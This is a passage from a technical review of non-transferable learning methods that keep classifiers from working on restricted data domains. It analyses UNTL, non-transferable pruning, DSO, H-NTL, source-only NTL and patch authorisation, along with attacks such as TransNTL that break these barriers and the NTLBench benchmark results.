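In *Non-transferable Pruning*, Ding, Su and colleagues (2024) come close to running that test. They used NTL to train a VGG-11 network that classifies MNIST digits but fails on USPS digits. They then froze its early layers and retrained the final linear layers on a tenth of the USPS data. At the best of three learning rates, accuracy on USPS reached 79%, the same as the best result from retraining the whole network. The frozen layers had evidently kept much of what an attacker needs to tell the digits apart, although USPS is an easy dataset and the paper gives no comparable figure for an undefended extractor.

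Other objectives supplement or replace the distance penalty. Some also act on the features, including one that directly targets the class structure that MMD does not account for. Others act on the outputs instead, training them to be wrong in a particular way.

### A domain classifier that needs no restricted labels

NTL's error term requires labelled restricted data, which can be hard to collect. Zeng and Lu (2022), in *Unsupervised Non-transferable Text Classification*, drop that term and keep only terms that separate the domains. Their method, UNTL, uses the language model BERT as its feature extractor and minimises

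$$L_{\mathrm{UNTL}} = L_{\mathrm{perm}} + \beta\, L_{\mathrm{DC}} - \lambda \min(c,\ \mathrm{MMD}).$$

$L_{\mathrm{perm}}$ is the classification loss on permitted text, and $L_{\mathrm{DC}}$ is the loss of a second classifier that predicts a text's domain from its representation. The weights are $\beta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. Some domain adaptation methods train the extractor to raise such a classifier's loss, whereas UNTL trains both the extractor and the classifier to lower it.

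Zeng and Lu added the domain classifier because MMD widens the average gap between domains but may leave the boundary unclear. The classifier also has a firmer link to domain information. Its average loss cannot be lower than the uncertainty about the domain that remains once the representation is known. With two equally common domains and losses measured in bits, this gives

$$I(Z;N) \ \ge\ 1 - \tfrac12 L_{\mathrm{DC}},$$

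where the factor of one half turns the sum of the two domains' losses into an average. A low classifier loss therefore guarantees a minimum of domain information, while Proposition 1 of the NTL paper sets only a maximum.

The main test used MultiNLI, a dataset for training models to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Zeng and Lu treated five of its genres, such as fiction and government documents, as the domains. After ordinary training on one genre, BERT scored between 71.6% and 80.4% on the others. UNTL reduced this to between 32.6% and 40.0% (chance is 33.3%) and lowered accuracy on the permitted genre by about one point on average. The original NTL loss, which uses labels from the restricted genres, brought average accuracy on those genres only slightly lower, to 34.9% compared with 35.3% for UNTL.

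The UNTL loss does not reward wrong answers, so accuracy probably falls because restricted representations move to a region where the head has had no training. Zeng and Lu observe that the model then tends to give every restricted text the same label, as happened with the points $\{10, 11\}$ in the one-dimensional example. Their theoretical argument is weaker. It uses a known result that restricted error is at most the permitted error plus half the divergence between the domains plus a constant. Increasing the divergence raises this limit, which allows more error but does not guarantee it.

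Removing the domain classifier barely changed average restricted accuracy (35.5%) but lowered permitted accuracy from 77.4% to 74.0%. Removing MMD instead raised restricted accuracy to 43.1%. A network can therefore learn to encode the domain and still predict correctly on some restricted inputs, perhaps because it encodes the domain in directions that don't affect the head's output.

UNTL can also include a secret key that restores access for selected users. In one version, the key is a fixed sentence placed before the text. Training pulls restricted texts with the sentence towards the permitted domain and pushes those without it away. Adding the sentence raised accuracy on restricted texts from 36.0% to 69.7%. In the other version, the key is an adapter, a small module that transforms the input embeddings and has 99,000 parameters, compared with BERT's 109 million. It raised accuracy from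 36.1% to 74.4%, close to the 75.0% average of ordinary training.

The keys work because the network retains the restricted ability, and a change as small as the adapter can be enough to access it. Zeng and Lu trained the adapter together with the network, so an attacker who starts with the finished network may find it harder to train a working adapter. They did not test any fine-tuning attacks.

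### Making restricted classes overlap

Like MMD, the domain classifier ignores class labels, so neither requires the restricted classes to overlap. Ding and colleagues assume an attacker who holds all the weights and some labelled restricted data. They point out that a high restricted loss can arise in two ways: the network may assign distinct classes to the wrong labels, or its features may no longer distinguish the classes. In the first case, fine-tuning can still exploit the features. Their loss therefore adds a third term to the permitted loss and the capped restricted error:

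$$L_{\mathrm{NTP}} = L_{\mathrm{perm}} - \min(\beta,\ \alpha L_{\mathrm{res}}) + \gamma\,\frac{\sum_{c}\|\bar z_c - \bar z\|}{\sum_{c}\sum_{i \in c}\|z_i - \bar z_c\|}.$$

All the representations in the fraction come from restricted data. $\bar z_c$ is the average representation of class $c$, and $\bar z$ is the average of those class averages. The numerator measures how far apart the classes are, and the denominator measures how widely the examples spread within each class. Training makes this ratio small, whereas Fisher discriminant analysis, a classical statistical method, looks for features that make this kind of ratio large.

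The table illustrates what the Fisher term adds, using four restricted representations at 10.0, 10.2, 11.0 and 11.2, with $\gamma = 1$. It shows three ways of assigning two of them to class A and two to class B.

| Classes from left to right | Class averages | Between-class spread | Within-class spread | Fisher ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | 10.1 and 11.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| A, B, A, B | 10.5 and 10.7 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
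| A, B, B, A | 10.6 and 10.6 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |

The four positions are the same in all three rows, so the MMD from any permitted domain is too. But the Fisher ratio falls from 2.5 to zero. A threshold at 10.6 classifies every point correctly in the first row, but no single threshold does so in the other two.

Moving all four points by the same amount or shrinking all the distances between them by the same factor leaves the ratio unchanged. The network therefore cannot satisfy the Fisher term by pushing the restricted domain further away or squeezing it into a smaller space, although either can raise MMD.

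The last row also shows that the classes can remain separable when the ratio is zero. The class averages coincide, but class A occupies the outer positions and class B the inner ones, and a head with one hidden layer could learn that rule. Ding and colleagues prove that, for two classes of equal size, some network minimises the ratio and makes the classes indistinguishable. They do this by pairing each example of one class with an example of the other and mapping both to the same point. But the A, B, B, A arrangement also minimises the ratio, and the theorem does not establish which kind of solution training will find.

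### Pruning the network

Non-transferable pruning, the method of Ding and colleagues, also sets most of the network's weights to zero. A preliminary experiment motivated this step. They trained a ResNet-18, another convolutional network, on USPS and then removed its smallest weights. Heavy pruning made the network a worse starting point for other datasets, although mild pruning sometimes made it a better one. Removing the weights all at once also severely reduced accuracy on the permitted data.

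They therefore prune gradually, using an optimisation method called the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). It keeps two copies of the weights, $W$ and $Z$, and repeats three steps. First, gradient descent trains $W$ on $L_{\mathrm{NTP}}$ while pulling it towards $Z$. Then ADMM recomputes $Z$ from $W$, moving every value towards zero and setting small values to exactly zero. Finally, it updates a variable $U$ that accumulates the remaining difference between the copies, which makes them agree over time. The cycle stops when the loss settles or enough weights are zero, by default up to 99%. An attacker can retrain the zeroed weights, but they no longer hold their pretrained values.

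Ding and colleagues also tried the method on two subsets of ImageNet, with a target of 80% zero weights. ImageNette has ten classes that are easy to tell apart, and ImageWoof has ten dog breeds. When ImageNette was the permitted set, accuracy on it fell from 83.3% to 81.7%, and accuracy on ImageWoof was 43.7%, compared with 64.8% for a network trained on ImageWoof itself. The results were worse when ImageWoof was permitted, with accuracy on it falling by about six points, to 58.6%, and accuracy on ImageNette still at 68.7%. The method also worked less well on networks pretrained without labels. In two of the three tested, the restricted classes still formed visible clusters.

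### Choosing which wrong answer to give

Several methods work on the outputs instead. CUTI-domain creates an artificial domain by mixing the styles of permitted and restricted images, and maximises the error on labelled restricted data and on the mixtures. This is meant to make the network rely on style features that only the permitted domain has, so that it fails where they are missing. *Say No to Freeloader* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea in a method called CUPI-domain. In the benchmark by Hong and colleagues, CUTI-domain had the best overall balance between permitted and restricted accuracy.

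Maximising an error is hard to do stably. Let $p_y$ be the probability that the network gives the correct class. When training maximises the loss $-\log p_y$, the gradient with respect to the correct class's score has magnitude $1 - p_y$. This is only 0.1 when the network gives the right answer 90% probability, but 0.99 when that probability has fallen to 1%. Training therefore changes confident correct answers slowly and applies the largest gradients to answers that are already wrong. Because the loss has no upper limit, training has no natural stopping point and may keep changing layers that the permitted task also uses.

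Minimising the loss towards a chosen wrong class $w$ reverses this pattern, because the push on that class's score is $1 - p_w$. With two classes, the push is 0.9 when the network gives the right class a probability of 90%, and falls to 0.01 when the wrong class reaches 99%. The updates shrink as the loss approaches its lower bound of zero.

NTL's cap on the error term instead stops the push abruptly. The cap is also hard to choose, and Ding and colleagues list it among the settings to which their method is sensitive. Hong and colleagues call an objective "untargeted" if it maximises an error or a distance, and "targeted" if it minimises a loss towards a substitute goal. They judge that targeted objectives converge better. By their definition, UNTL's domain classifier and the Fisher term are targeted objectives for features.

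Wang, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Specified Optimization for Deployment Authorization*, use wrong labels as the target. Their method, DSO, replaces each label with the next one, so that class 1 becomes class 2 and the last class becomes the first. If the owner has restricted images without labels, a variant called TDSO takes the network's own predictions $\hat y$ and shifts those:

$$L_{\mathrm{TDSO}} = \sum_i \ell\big(f(x_i^{\mathrm{perm}}),\, y_i\big) + \sum_j \ell\big(f(x_j^{\mathrm{res}}),\, \hat y_j + 1\big).$$

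DSO itself uses no restricted data. It applies the shifted labels to permitted images and gives more weight to the images on which the wrong-label loss is largest, with a limit on how uneven the weights can be. Permitted images therefore appear with correct labels in one part of the loss and wrong labels in the other, and a scaling factor keeps the second part from outweighing the first. Wang, Chi and colleagues report that the two methods outperform earlier ones on six image benchmarks.

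However, if training succeeded perfectly, the correct labels could be recovered by reversing the shift, just as one can flip the answers of a two-class classifier that is always wrong. A network can label every image of class 1 as class 2 only if it still recognises class 1, so this objective rewards keeping the class information that the Fisher term tries to remove. SOPHON, a method that simulates fine-tuning during training, includes among its targets a uniform distribution over the classes, which would leave no such pattern in the outputs.

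H-NTL, the method of *Improving Non-Transferable Representation Learning by Harnessing Content and Style*, uses a target that should be unrelated to the class. It assumes that every image has content, which determines its label, and style, which determines its domain. In the paper's example, a wildlife park wants its camel and sheep classifier to work on pictures taken in the wild but not on those from a zoo. The content is the animal, and the style is everything else, including the surroundings.

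Training has two stages and needs labels from both domains. The first stage trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few variables and reconstructs it from them. One encoder extracts the content, which a classifier uses to predict the label. A second encoder extracts the style, which another classifier uses to predict the domain. The decoder rebuilds the image from both. In the second stage, the final classifier learns to match the content on permitted images and the style on restricted ones. For restricted images, Hong and colleagues minimise $\mathrm{KL}(f(x_{\mathrm{res}}),\, f_{\mathrm{sty}}(x_{\mathrm{res}}))$, where $f_{\mathrm{sty}}$ is the style output. On CIFAR10 and STL10, they found that H-NTL reduced restricted accuracy to chance and lowered permitted accuracy by one point, compared with about four for NTL.

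The H-NTL paper defines ideal restricted representations as independent of both the labels and the permitted representations. If the restricted representations were independent of the labels, no new head could recover the classes from the frozen features. That would be a stronger guarantee than MMD or a zero Fisher ratio provides.

In practice, the method requires style to be almost unrelated to the label within the restricted domain. If the zoo kept its camels on sand and its sheep on grass, the style target would reveal the animal. The extractor must also still recognise camels and sheep in the wild, so the network keeps much of the processing that an attacker needs. Fine-tuning would only have to make the network apply that processing to zoo pictures again.

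### Measuring the attacker's head start

Most of these methods report restricted accuracy before any attack, or after fine-tuning on one fixed amount of data. Ding and colleagues propose a measure that covers a range of data sizes, the area under the sample-wise learning curve (SLC-AUC). They fine-tune the protected network on restricted datasets of increasing size and train a network from random weights on the same datasets. If $a_{\mathrm{prot}}(n)$ and $a_{\mathrm{new}}(n)$ are the resulting accuracies with $n$ examples, the measure is the area between the two curves on a logarithmic scale:

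$$\text{SLC-AUC} = \int \big[a_{\mathrm{prot}}(n) - a_{\mathrm{new}}(n)\big]\, d\log n.$$

A positive value means that the protected weights still help the attacker on balance. Suppose, for example, that two protected networks both have 10% restricted accuracy before the attack, and that fine-tuning gives these results:

| Restricted examples | Random weights | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|---|
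| 100 | 30% | 70% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 85% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 95% | 94% |

The two networks look equally good before the attack and almost equally bad after 10,000 examples. But network P reaches 70% with 100 examples, while a new network needs 1,000. With base-10 logarithms and straight lines between the points, P scores 0.35 and Q scores −0.08. The logarithmic scale gives the step from 100 to 1,000 examples the same weight as that from 1,000 to 10,000, so the score reflects gains on small datasets, where pretrained weights usually help most.

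Ding and colleagues computed the measure for all 20 pairs of the five digit datasets. NTL and CUTI-domain both scored above zero on every pair, averaging 1.04 and 1.27 respectively. Both had low restricted accuracy before the attack, yet their weights still gave the attacker a head start. The comparison has no scores for undefended networks, so it does not show how much of the original head start either method removed.

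Non-transferable pruning scored below zero on 16 of the 20 pairs. Its average over these pairs is −0.40, although the paper's abstract gives −0.54 for "diverse pairs". The highest scores, 0.50 and 0.51, were for transfer between SVHN and SYN-D in either direction. Both datasets contain coloured digits, and Ding and colleagues conclude that it is hard to stop all useful information from passing between such similar datasets.

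A score below zero indicates no more protection than a score of zero, because an attacker can always discard the weights and train from scratch. A negative score may also reflect general damage, since it compares a network that has lost most of its weights with an intact one that has random weights. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the pruned network could still learn harmless new tasks.

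SLC-AUC varies the amount of data but keeps the training settings fixed, which can also hide a weakness. When MNIST was the permitted domain and the attack used a tenth of the USPS data, fully fine-tuning the CUTI-domain network gave 56% accuracy at the learning rate used for the main comparison and 96% at a rate a hundred times lower.

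## When the restricted domain is not known in advance

Most of the methods above need some samples from the restricted domain. An owner often has none, because the restricted domain is everything outside the permitted domain, and nobody can collect and label all of that. Wang and colleagues therefore designed source-only NTL, a version of non-transferable learning that uses only permitted data. The owner creates substitute domains, trains the network to fail on them, and relies on that failure extending to real data not used in training. Developers of language models rely on similar generalisation when attackers pursue a kind of harm missing from the defence's training data.

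### Inventing domains with a generator

The substitutes come from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator $G$ turns random noise $\epsilon$ and a label $y$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ has a feature extractor $D_z$ with two classifiers on top. One predicts whether an image is real or generated, and the other, $D_m$, predicts its label. The discriminator trains to separate real images from generated ones and to label the real ones correctly, while the generator trains to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. An extra step updates both networks so that $D_m$ predicts the label $y$ from which an image was generated.

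The finished generator imitates the permitted domain. Wang and colleagues then freeze the discriminator and retrain the generator to move a set distance $d$ away from that domain, minimising

$$L_{\mathrm{aug}} = -\min\big\{d,\ \mathrm{MMD}\big(D_z(x),\, D_z(G(\epsilon, y))\big)\big\} + \mathrm{CE}\big(D_m(G(\epsilon, y)),\, y\big).$$

The first term increases the MMD between real and generated images until it reaches $d$. The second, a cross-entropy classification loss, keeps the intended label recognisable. Without it, the generator could reach the required distance by producing meaningless images, and a classifier that fails on those might still classify real digits from another source correctly. However, because $D_m$ was trained only on images close to the permitted domain, it may assign the intended label to an image that no longer looks like that digit to a person.

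Wang and colleagues use five short distances, from 0.1 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. In the one-dimensional example with the fixed kernel, shifting the pair $\{0, 1\}$ by 0.4 gives an MMD of about 0.1, and shifting it by 1 gives 0.49. The furthest substitute would therefore be close to $\{1, 2\}$, which still shares a point with the permitted domain. By comparison, two well-separated pairs have an MMD of 1.37. The comparison is rough because the real distances are between high-dimensional features, but it suggests that the generated domains are close to the permitted one.

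Following the gradient of MMD might also move every substitute in the same direction. To vary the direction, Wang and colleagues copy the trained GAN and divide the generator into four equal parts. For one direction they freeze the first part and train the rest, for the next they freeze the first two parts, and so on. Each version has to reach the distance $d$ by changing a different share of its layers. As described, the fourth direction would freeze the whole generator and leave nothing to train, so the code presumably differs slightly. The loss also doesn't require the directions to be far apart.

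Five distances and four directions give 20 sets of generated images. The combined sets replace the restricted domain in the NTL loss, and training proceeds as before.

### Results on digits, and the weak cases

The test used the same five datasets of digits as before. Each cell gives accuracy (in %) after ordinary training, followed by accuracy after source-only NTL. The diagonal cells show accuracy on the permitted domains.

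| Tested on | MNIST permitted | USPS permitted | SVHN permitted | MNIST-M permitted | SYN-D permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9 → 98.9 | 84.7 → 6.7 | 52.0 → 12.3 | 97.0 → 14.7 | 60.4 → 39.2 |
| USPS | 86.4 → 13.8 | 99.8 → 98.9 | 69.0 → 8.9 | 80.0 → 7.8 | 74.6 → 9.5 |
| SVHN | 33.3 → 20.8 | 26.8 → 6.0 | 89.5 → 88.0 | 47.8 → 7.8 | 37.8 → 11.4 |
| MNIST-M | 57.4 → 13.4 | 31.5 → 10.1 | 34.7 → 11.3 | 91.3 → 89.1 | 35.0 → 20.7 |
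| SYN-D | 35.7 → 11.0 | 37.5 → 8.6 | 55.1 → 12.7 | 45.5 → 20.1 | 97.2 → 96.9 |

Restricted accuracy averaged 13.3% over the 20 pairs, compared with 11.0% when the owner knew the restricted domain, so not knowing it made little difference on average. But accuracy stayed above 20% in four pairs, and the barrier from SYN-D to MNIST was much weaker than the others: accuracy fell only from 60.4% to 39.2%. The reported error range for that result is about one point, so chance variation between runs does not explain it.

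Distance from the generated domains might explain the four weak pairs. A generator that moves only a short way from SYN-D's noisy backgrounds may never produce anything like MNIST's plain ones. Three of the four pairs also had ordinary accuracy below 50%, which suggests that the two domains were already far apart. However, USPS digits are plain too, and accuracy on them fell from 74.6% to 9.5% with SYN-D as the permitted domain. Accuracy on MNIST fell to 14.7% when the permitted domain was MNIST-M, which also has varied backgrounds, so distance is at best part of the explanation. The obvious test would be to measure how far each real dataset lies from the 20 generated ones, which Wang and colleagues did not do.

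Choosing the scaling factors is also difficult. On VisDA, where the permitted images are computer renderings of objects and the restricted ones are photographs, restricted accuracy was 14.6% with the default values. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raised it to 28.4%, and lowering $\alpha'$ by the same amount raised it to 32.5%. Permitted accuracy stayed within a point of its default value in both cases, so an owner with no restricted data would have had no sign that the barrier had weakened.

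### Other sources of invented domains

CUTI-domain and its successor CUPI-domain add images with random styles, which they use alongside images from NTL's generator. According to Hong and colleagues, both methods create these styles by injecting Gaussian noise into adaptive instance normalisation, which changes an image's style by resetting the mean and spread of each feature channel. Wang, Wang and colleagues look for an intermediate domain that accentuates the difference between two domains, whereas domain adaptation methods often construct one to bridge the gap. The approach assumes that unseen domains differ from the permitted one mainly in properties that channel statistics capture, such as colour, contrast and texture.

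H-NTL works without a generator by applying strong image augmentation to the permitted images, such as blurring them, sharpening them or inverting their brightest pixels, and treating all the altered copies as restricted. The altered images still show the same objects, so their labels are more trustworthy than those of generated images. But the method assumes that a few artificial changes of style can represent natural ones. Webcam pictures of office objects differ from shop photographs in sharpness, viewpoint and background, and blurring a shop photograph doesn't change its viewpoint or background.

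Some owners have only the trained model and lack even the permitted data, for instance because it is private. *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Model and Dataset Intelligence* (2024) describes mask pruning (MAP) for this case. MAP learns which weights to remove so that error rises on the restricted domain but stays low on the permitted one, assuming that some weights matter specifically to the restricted domain. It also generates its own images, with an added term that reduces the mutual information between generated and permitted samples so that their styles differ more.

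### Worst-case reweighting

DSO, the method that trains on shifted labels, creates no new images. Wang, Chi and colleagues assume that an owner only needs to block domains close to the permitted one, because an ordinary classifier already does badly on distant ones. For example, a classifier trained on VOC2007 photographs scored about 92% on the Caltech101 collection but 51% on LabelMe, so in their view only Caltech101 needs to be blocked.

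They therefore consider every distribution within a fixed divergence of the permitted data and train against the worst of them. Their chosen divergence is easy to compute but allows only distributions made of the same images in different proportions, so DSO only reweights the permitted images. Wang, Chi and colleagues acknowledge that other measures, such as the Wasserstein distance, would allow new images, but consider them too hard to compute.

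They also offer a guarantee for domains outside this neighbourhood. Let $\ell$ be the loss towards the wrong label, $M$ its maximum, and $D$ the divergence between a restricted distribution and one inside the neighbourhood. With the published settings, the argument gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{res}}[\ell] \ \le\ \sqrt{(1 + 2D)\, M\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{near}}[\ell]}.$$

(The published bound omits the 1, but without it the loss would be zero whenever the two distributions coincide.) If the network reliably mislabels inputs from the nearby distribution, it must also tend to mislabel inputs from the restricted one.

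The guarantee does not cover the cases that matter most. Handwritten digits and house numbers have practically no images in common, so $D$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The neighbourhood also contains the permitted distribution, where an accurate classifier has a high wrong-label loss, so the worst-case loss over the neighbourhood can be small only if the classifier stops working for its owner.

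The algorithm in *Appendix of Domain Specified Optimization* (2023) may avoid this conflict by departing from the formula. The formula gives most weight to the images the classifier labels correctly with the most confidence, because their wrong-label loss is largest. The algorithm instead computes the weights from the correct-label loss, which favours images that are hard to classify. If a two-class network gives the right answer 99% probability on one image and 30% on another, the formula gives more weight to the first and the algorithm to the second. Training wrong labels on hard images does less damage to accuracy on the permitted domain and may push the network to fail on anything unusual, but the theory describes a different procedure.

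Wang, Chi and colleagues also respond to the worry that an attacker could undo the shifted labels. They argue that users would not know the shifting rule, and report that random wrong labels, which nobody can reverse, also worked on two benchmarks.

### A rerun with weaker results

The same appendix compares DSO with source-only NTL, rerun from the original code, and NTL performed much worse than originally reported. With SYN-D as the permitted domain, NTL reduced accuracy on MNIST only from 88% to 84%. With MNIST-M as the permitted domain, accuracy on MNIST fell from 96% to 53%, compared with the 14.7% reported in the original paper. Across the 20 digit pairs, accuracy on the restricted domain averaged 64% after ordinary training, 47% after source-only NTL and 40% after DSO. On VLCS, which combines four photograph collections, source-only NTL lowered average restricted accuracy by less than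 three percentage points whichever collection was permitted.

Wang, Chi and colleagues say that the original source-only experiments added a mark to the training images by default, and that they removed it for a fair comparison. But the NTL paper reports its results for marked images separately, so removing the mark may not explain the gap. The ordinary classifiers trained on SYN-D also had different accuracies on MNIST, 60.4% in one paper and 88% in the other. Wang, Chi and colleagues had an interest in their competing method, DSO, comparing well, although it also did poorly by the standard of the original NTL figures.

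A generator might fall short because it produces domains at a few distances in a few directions, while infinitely many other domains lie equally close to the permitted one. A network could also satisfy the NTL loss by detecting traces that the generator leaves in its images and that real restricted images would not contain. Neither paper tests whether this happens.

A further comparison used 16 transfers on which ordinary training exceeded 80% accuracy, and counted a barrier as successful if it brought accuracy below 70%. DSO succeeded on 15 and source-only NTL on four. The threshold is generous, and one of DSO's successes left accuracy at 69.5%. When the owner had unlabelled restricted digits, the variant TDSO reduced average accuracy to about 8%, compared with 40% for DSO. In these experiments, having data from the restricted domain made far more difference than the choice of method for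 generating a substitute.

### Authorisation by patch

An owner can mark the permitted domain instead of describing it only by its content. Wang and colleagues train a network that works only on permitted images carrying a faint pattern, which they call a patch. The restricted set consists of the same images without the patch, plus generated images with and without it. This reverses their ownership test, in which the network fails on marked images.

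The patch adds a fixed value to the red channel of every pixel whose row or column number is even, which changes three quarters of the pixels. The value, out of a maximum of 255, is 20 for MNIST, USPS and SVHN, 80 for the more complex digit images and for CIFAR10 and STL10, and 100 for VisDA.

On the digit datasets, accuracy on marked permitted images ranged from 88.9% to 98.9%, and average accuracy on everything else was between 9.1% and 19.2%. Accuracy on some marked images from other datasets was much higher than these averages. The network trained on marked MNIST-M images scored 42.7% on marked MNIST images, but only 9.5% on unmarked ones. Adding the mark therefore restored a good part of the transfer that the defence was supposed to block, although an ordinary MNIST-M classifier reaches 97.0%. A network trained on marked CIFAR10 images scored 42.3% on marked STL10 images and 13.5% on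 unmarked ones. Wang and colleagues consider 42.7% low enough to discourage users.

The patch has a larger weakness when someone copies the model to use on the kind of data it was made for. The MNIST network scored 98.5% with the patch and 11.6% without it, so anyone who can reproduce the patch gets the model's full accuracy. Wang and colleagues say they did not study whether the patch can be forged and leave that to future work. Wang, Chi and colleagues point out that the scheme fails if an attacker imitates the patch. This would be easy, because subtracting an unmarked image from its marked copy reveals the pattern. Wang and colleagues presented NTL as a safeguard against leaked secret keys, but the patch is itself a secret that every authorised user's images contain.

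## How the barriers in image models hold up under attack

Wang and colleagues tested NTL against attackers who have the weights, but only as an ownership mark, where the network must fail on permitted images that carry the faint patch. The patch lowers an ordinary classifier's accuracy by at most 9.4 percentage points, but it lowers the accuracy of the MNIST network trained with NTL from 98.9% to 10.2%.

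Six published watermark-removal methods were tested on eight such networks, each trained on a different dataset. Four of the methods fine-tune the network for 200 passes over 30% of its training data, and one of these four first replaces the head with a random one. The fifth method writes a second watermark over the first, and the sixth prunes 70% of the weights. In all 48 cases, accuracy on marked images stayed between 9.1% and 16.3%. Pruning mostly hurt the permitted task. In the SVHN network, it reduced accuracy on unmarked images from 89.0% to 56.7%, while accuracy on marked images stayed at 9.7%.

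Wang and colleagues attribute the result to how the network stores the watermark. Older watermarks rely on the network memorising its response to a few odd images, and later training can erase that memory. NTL instead ties the failure to features that all marked images share and that the main task hardly uses.

A simpler explanation is that these attacks did little to change the network. It already classified the permitted images well, so further training on them produced small gradients, and none of those images showed how to treat a marked one. The result with a new head also fits this explanation. In the one-dimensional example, a new head trained on the permitted points 0 and 1 would still put the restricted points 10 and 11 in the same class. The tests therefore show that the barrier survives fine-tuning that isn't aimed at removing it.

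### A failure that spreads beyond the restricted domain

Hong, Shen and Liu (2024), in *Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile*, found a way to target the barrier by studying how networks classify images from neither domain. They trained networks with MNIST as the permitted domain and MNIST-M as the restricted one, then tested them on MNIST digits with random noise added and on two digit datasets not used in training. The table gives accuracy in %.

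| Test images | Ordinary training | NTL | CUTI-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, noise level 0.1 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.6 |
| MNIST, noise level 0.5 | 95.6 | 66.1 | 9.1 |
| MNIST, noise level 1.0 | 72.1 | 29.9 | 9.1 |
| SVHN | 37.9 | 12.3 | 10.0 |
| SYN-D | 35.3 | 13.5 | 10.3 |

The owner wanted the CUTI-domain network to fail only on MNIST-M, but it also failed on almost everything that differed from clean MNIST. This is a problem for the owner too, because a licensed customer with a poor scanner might find that the network stops working on digits that an ordinary classifier reads with 95.6% accuracy.

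With CIFAR10 as the permitted domain and STL10 as the restricted one, the defended networks also erred in a recognisable way, assigning practically all restricted images to a single class with great confidence. They tended to assign slightly noisy CIFAR10 images to that class too. As the noise increased, the defended networks became more confident, whereas an ordinary classifier became less so.

Hong and colleagues trace this to the shape of the loss around the trained weights. The loss on permitted images has a sharp minimum, while the loss on restricted images is comparatively flat. Earlier work links flat minima to better generalisation, so Hong and colleagues conclude that the model's trained failure on restricted images generalises more widely than its trained skill on permitted ones. Their evidence is a set of plotted loss surfaces, which fit the explanation but do not establish that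 flatness is the cause.

Hong and colleagues' attack, TransNTL, relies on the fact that lightly altered permitted images set off the same errors as restricted images. Fine-tuning the network to repair its errors on the altered images therefore also repairs many of its errors on restricted ones. The attacker needs the weights and a tenth of the labelled permitted data, but no data from the restricted domain. Hong and colleagues report that accuracy on the restricted domain rose by up to about 72 percentage points. The attack worked on networks trained with and without knowledge of the restricted domain, and on both commercial uses that Wang and colleagues had proposed, ownership marks and authorisation by patch.

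The amount of data cannot explain the difference from the watermark tests, where fine-tuning with three times as large a share achieved nothing. The attacker's data also cannot have taught the network what restricted images look like. The network must have used its permitted skill to recognise many of the restricted objects, either because it already could once the learned failure no longer interfered, or because it learned to tolerate changes in appearance.

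Hong and colleagues propose removing the excess failure before release. They add a term to the NTL or CUTI-domain loss that makes the network respond to perturbed permitted images as it does to the originals, so an attacker has no errors on those images to repair. They report that this defence works against TransNTL, and it should also help the customer with the poor scanner.

However, the repair conflicts with what an owner needs if they do not know the restricted domain and want the network to fail on anything unfamiliar. For such an owner, H-NTL trains the network to fail on altered copies of permitted images, while the repair requires correct answers on very similar images. An ownership patch is also a small perturbation of a permitted image, so the network would have to fail on patched images while ignoring other perturbations of similar size.

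### NTLBench

NTLBench, the benchmark in the 2025 survey by Hong and colleagues, provides a broader comparison of five defences with public code: NTL, CUTI-domain, CUPI-domain, H-NTL and SOPHON, the one that simulates fine-tuning during training. The software supports nine datasets with more than 116 domain pairs, five network families and 15 attacks, but the published results use one architecture, VGG-13, and 64-by-64-pixel images. For each defence, Hong and colleagues tried five values around the original settings and kept the best.

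Before any attack, models with ordinary training averaged 83.0% accuracy on permitted data and 43.0% on restricted data across the nine datasets. With the defences, average accuracy on permitted data ranged from 79.0% for H-NTL to 69.6% for CUPI-domain. Much of CUPI-domain's loss came from Office-Home, where its accuracy on permitted data fell from 66.4% to 11.6%, and DomainNet, where it fell from 45.6% to 0.8%. NTL also performed poorly on these two datasets.

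The attack results come only from CIFAR10 and STL10. This choice favours most of the defences, because on these datasets four of the five reduced accuracy on the restricted domain to roughly chance while losing less than five points on the permitted one. The fifth, SOPHON, lost almost 19 points on the permitted domain and still scored 24.8% on restricted images.

Every attacker in the benchmark has the model's weights and data equal in size to 10% of the training set, and trains for at most 50 passes over that data. Five of the attacks use labelled permitted data, four use labelled restricted data, and six use unlabelled restricted data. For each group, the table shows the attack that produced the highest accuracy on restricted data, with TransNTL listed separately. Each cell gives accuracy on permitted data and then on restricted data, in %. An undefended, unattacked network scores 88.2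 / 65.7.

| Defence | No attack | Permitted data, ordinary fine-tuning | Permitted data, TransNTL | Labelled restricted data, fine-tuning | Unlabelled restricted data, adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 83.9 / 9.9 | 84.2 / 10.0 | 81.7 / 44.3 | 23.9 / 37.8 | 71.5 / 52.8 |
| CUTI-domain | 85.1 / 10.7 | 85.3 / 10.9 | 81.3 / 61.0 | 13.3 / 15.9 | 76.1 / 63.8 |
| H-NTL | 87.2 / 9.9 | 87.8 / 16.2 | 86.3 / 63.7 | 84.7 / 53.3 | 85.0 / 42.1 |
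| SOPHON | 69.5 / 24.8 | 82.2 / 38.1 | 83.8 / 60.1 | 68.0 / 72.9 | 64.8 / 56.7 |
| CUPI-domain | 86.0 / 11.3 | 85.3 / 11.4 | 83.1 / 60.6 | 51.9 / 58.4 | 82.4 / 43.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on permitted data recovered almost no accuracy on the blocked domain for NTL, CUTI-domain and CUPI-domain, which is consistent with the watermark tests. Blocked-domain accuracy rose by 6 points for H-NTL and 13 for SOPHON. For SOPHON, the same training also raised accuracy on the permitted domain from 69.5% to 82.2%, so a licensed customer who fine-tunes the network on permitted data for a legitimate reason would unintentionally weaken the barrier.

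TransNTL broke all five barriers using the same kind and amount of data. NTL had lowered restricted accuracy from 65.7% to 9.9%, and TransNTL restored 34.4 of those 55.8 points, or 62%. For the other four defences, it restored between 86% and 96% of the lost accuracy. Permitted accuracy fell by less than four points for four of the defences and rose by 14 for SOPHON, so the attacker had a single network that worked on both domains.

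### When more information gives a weaker attack

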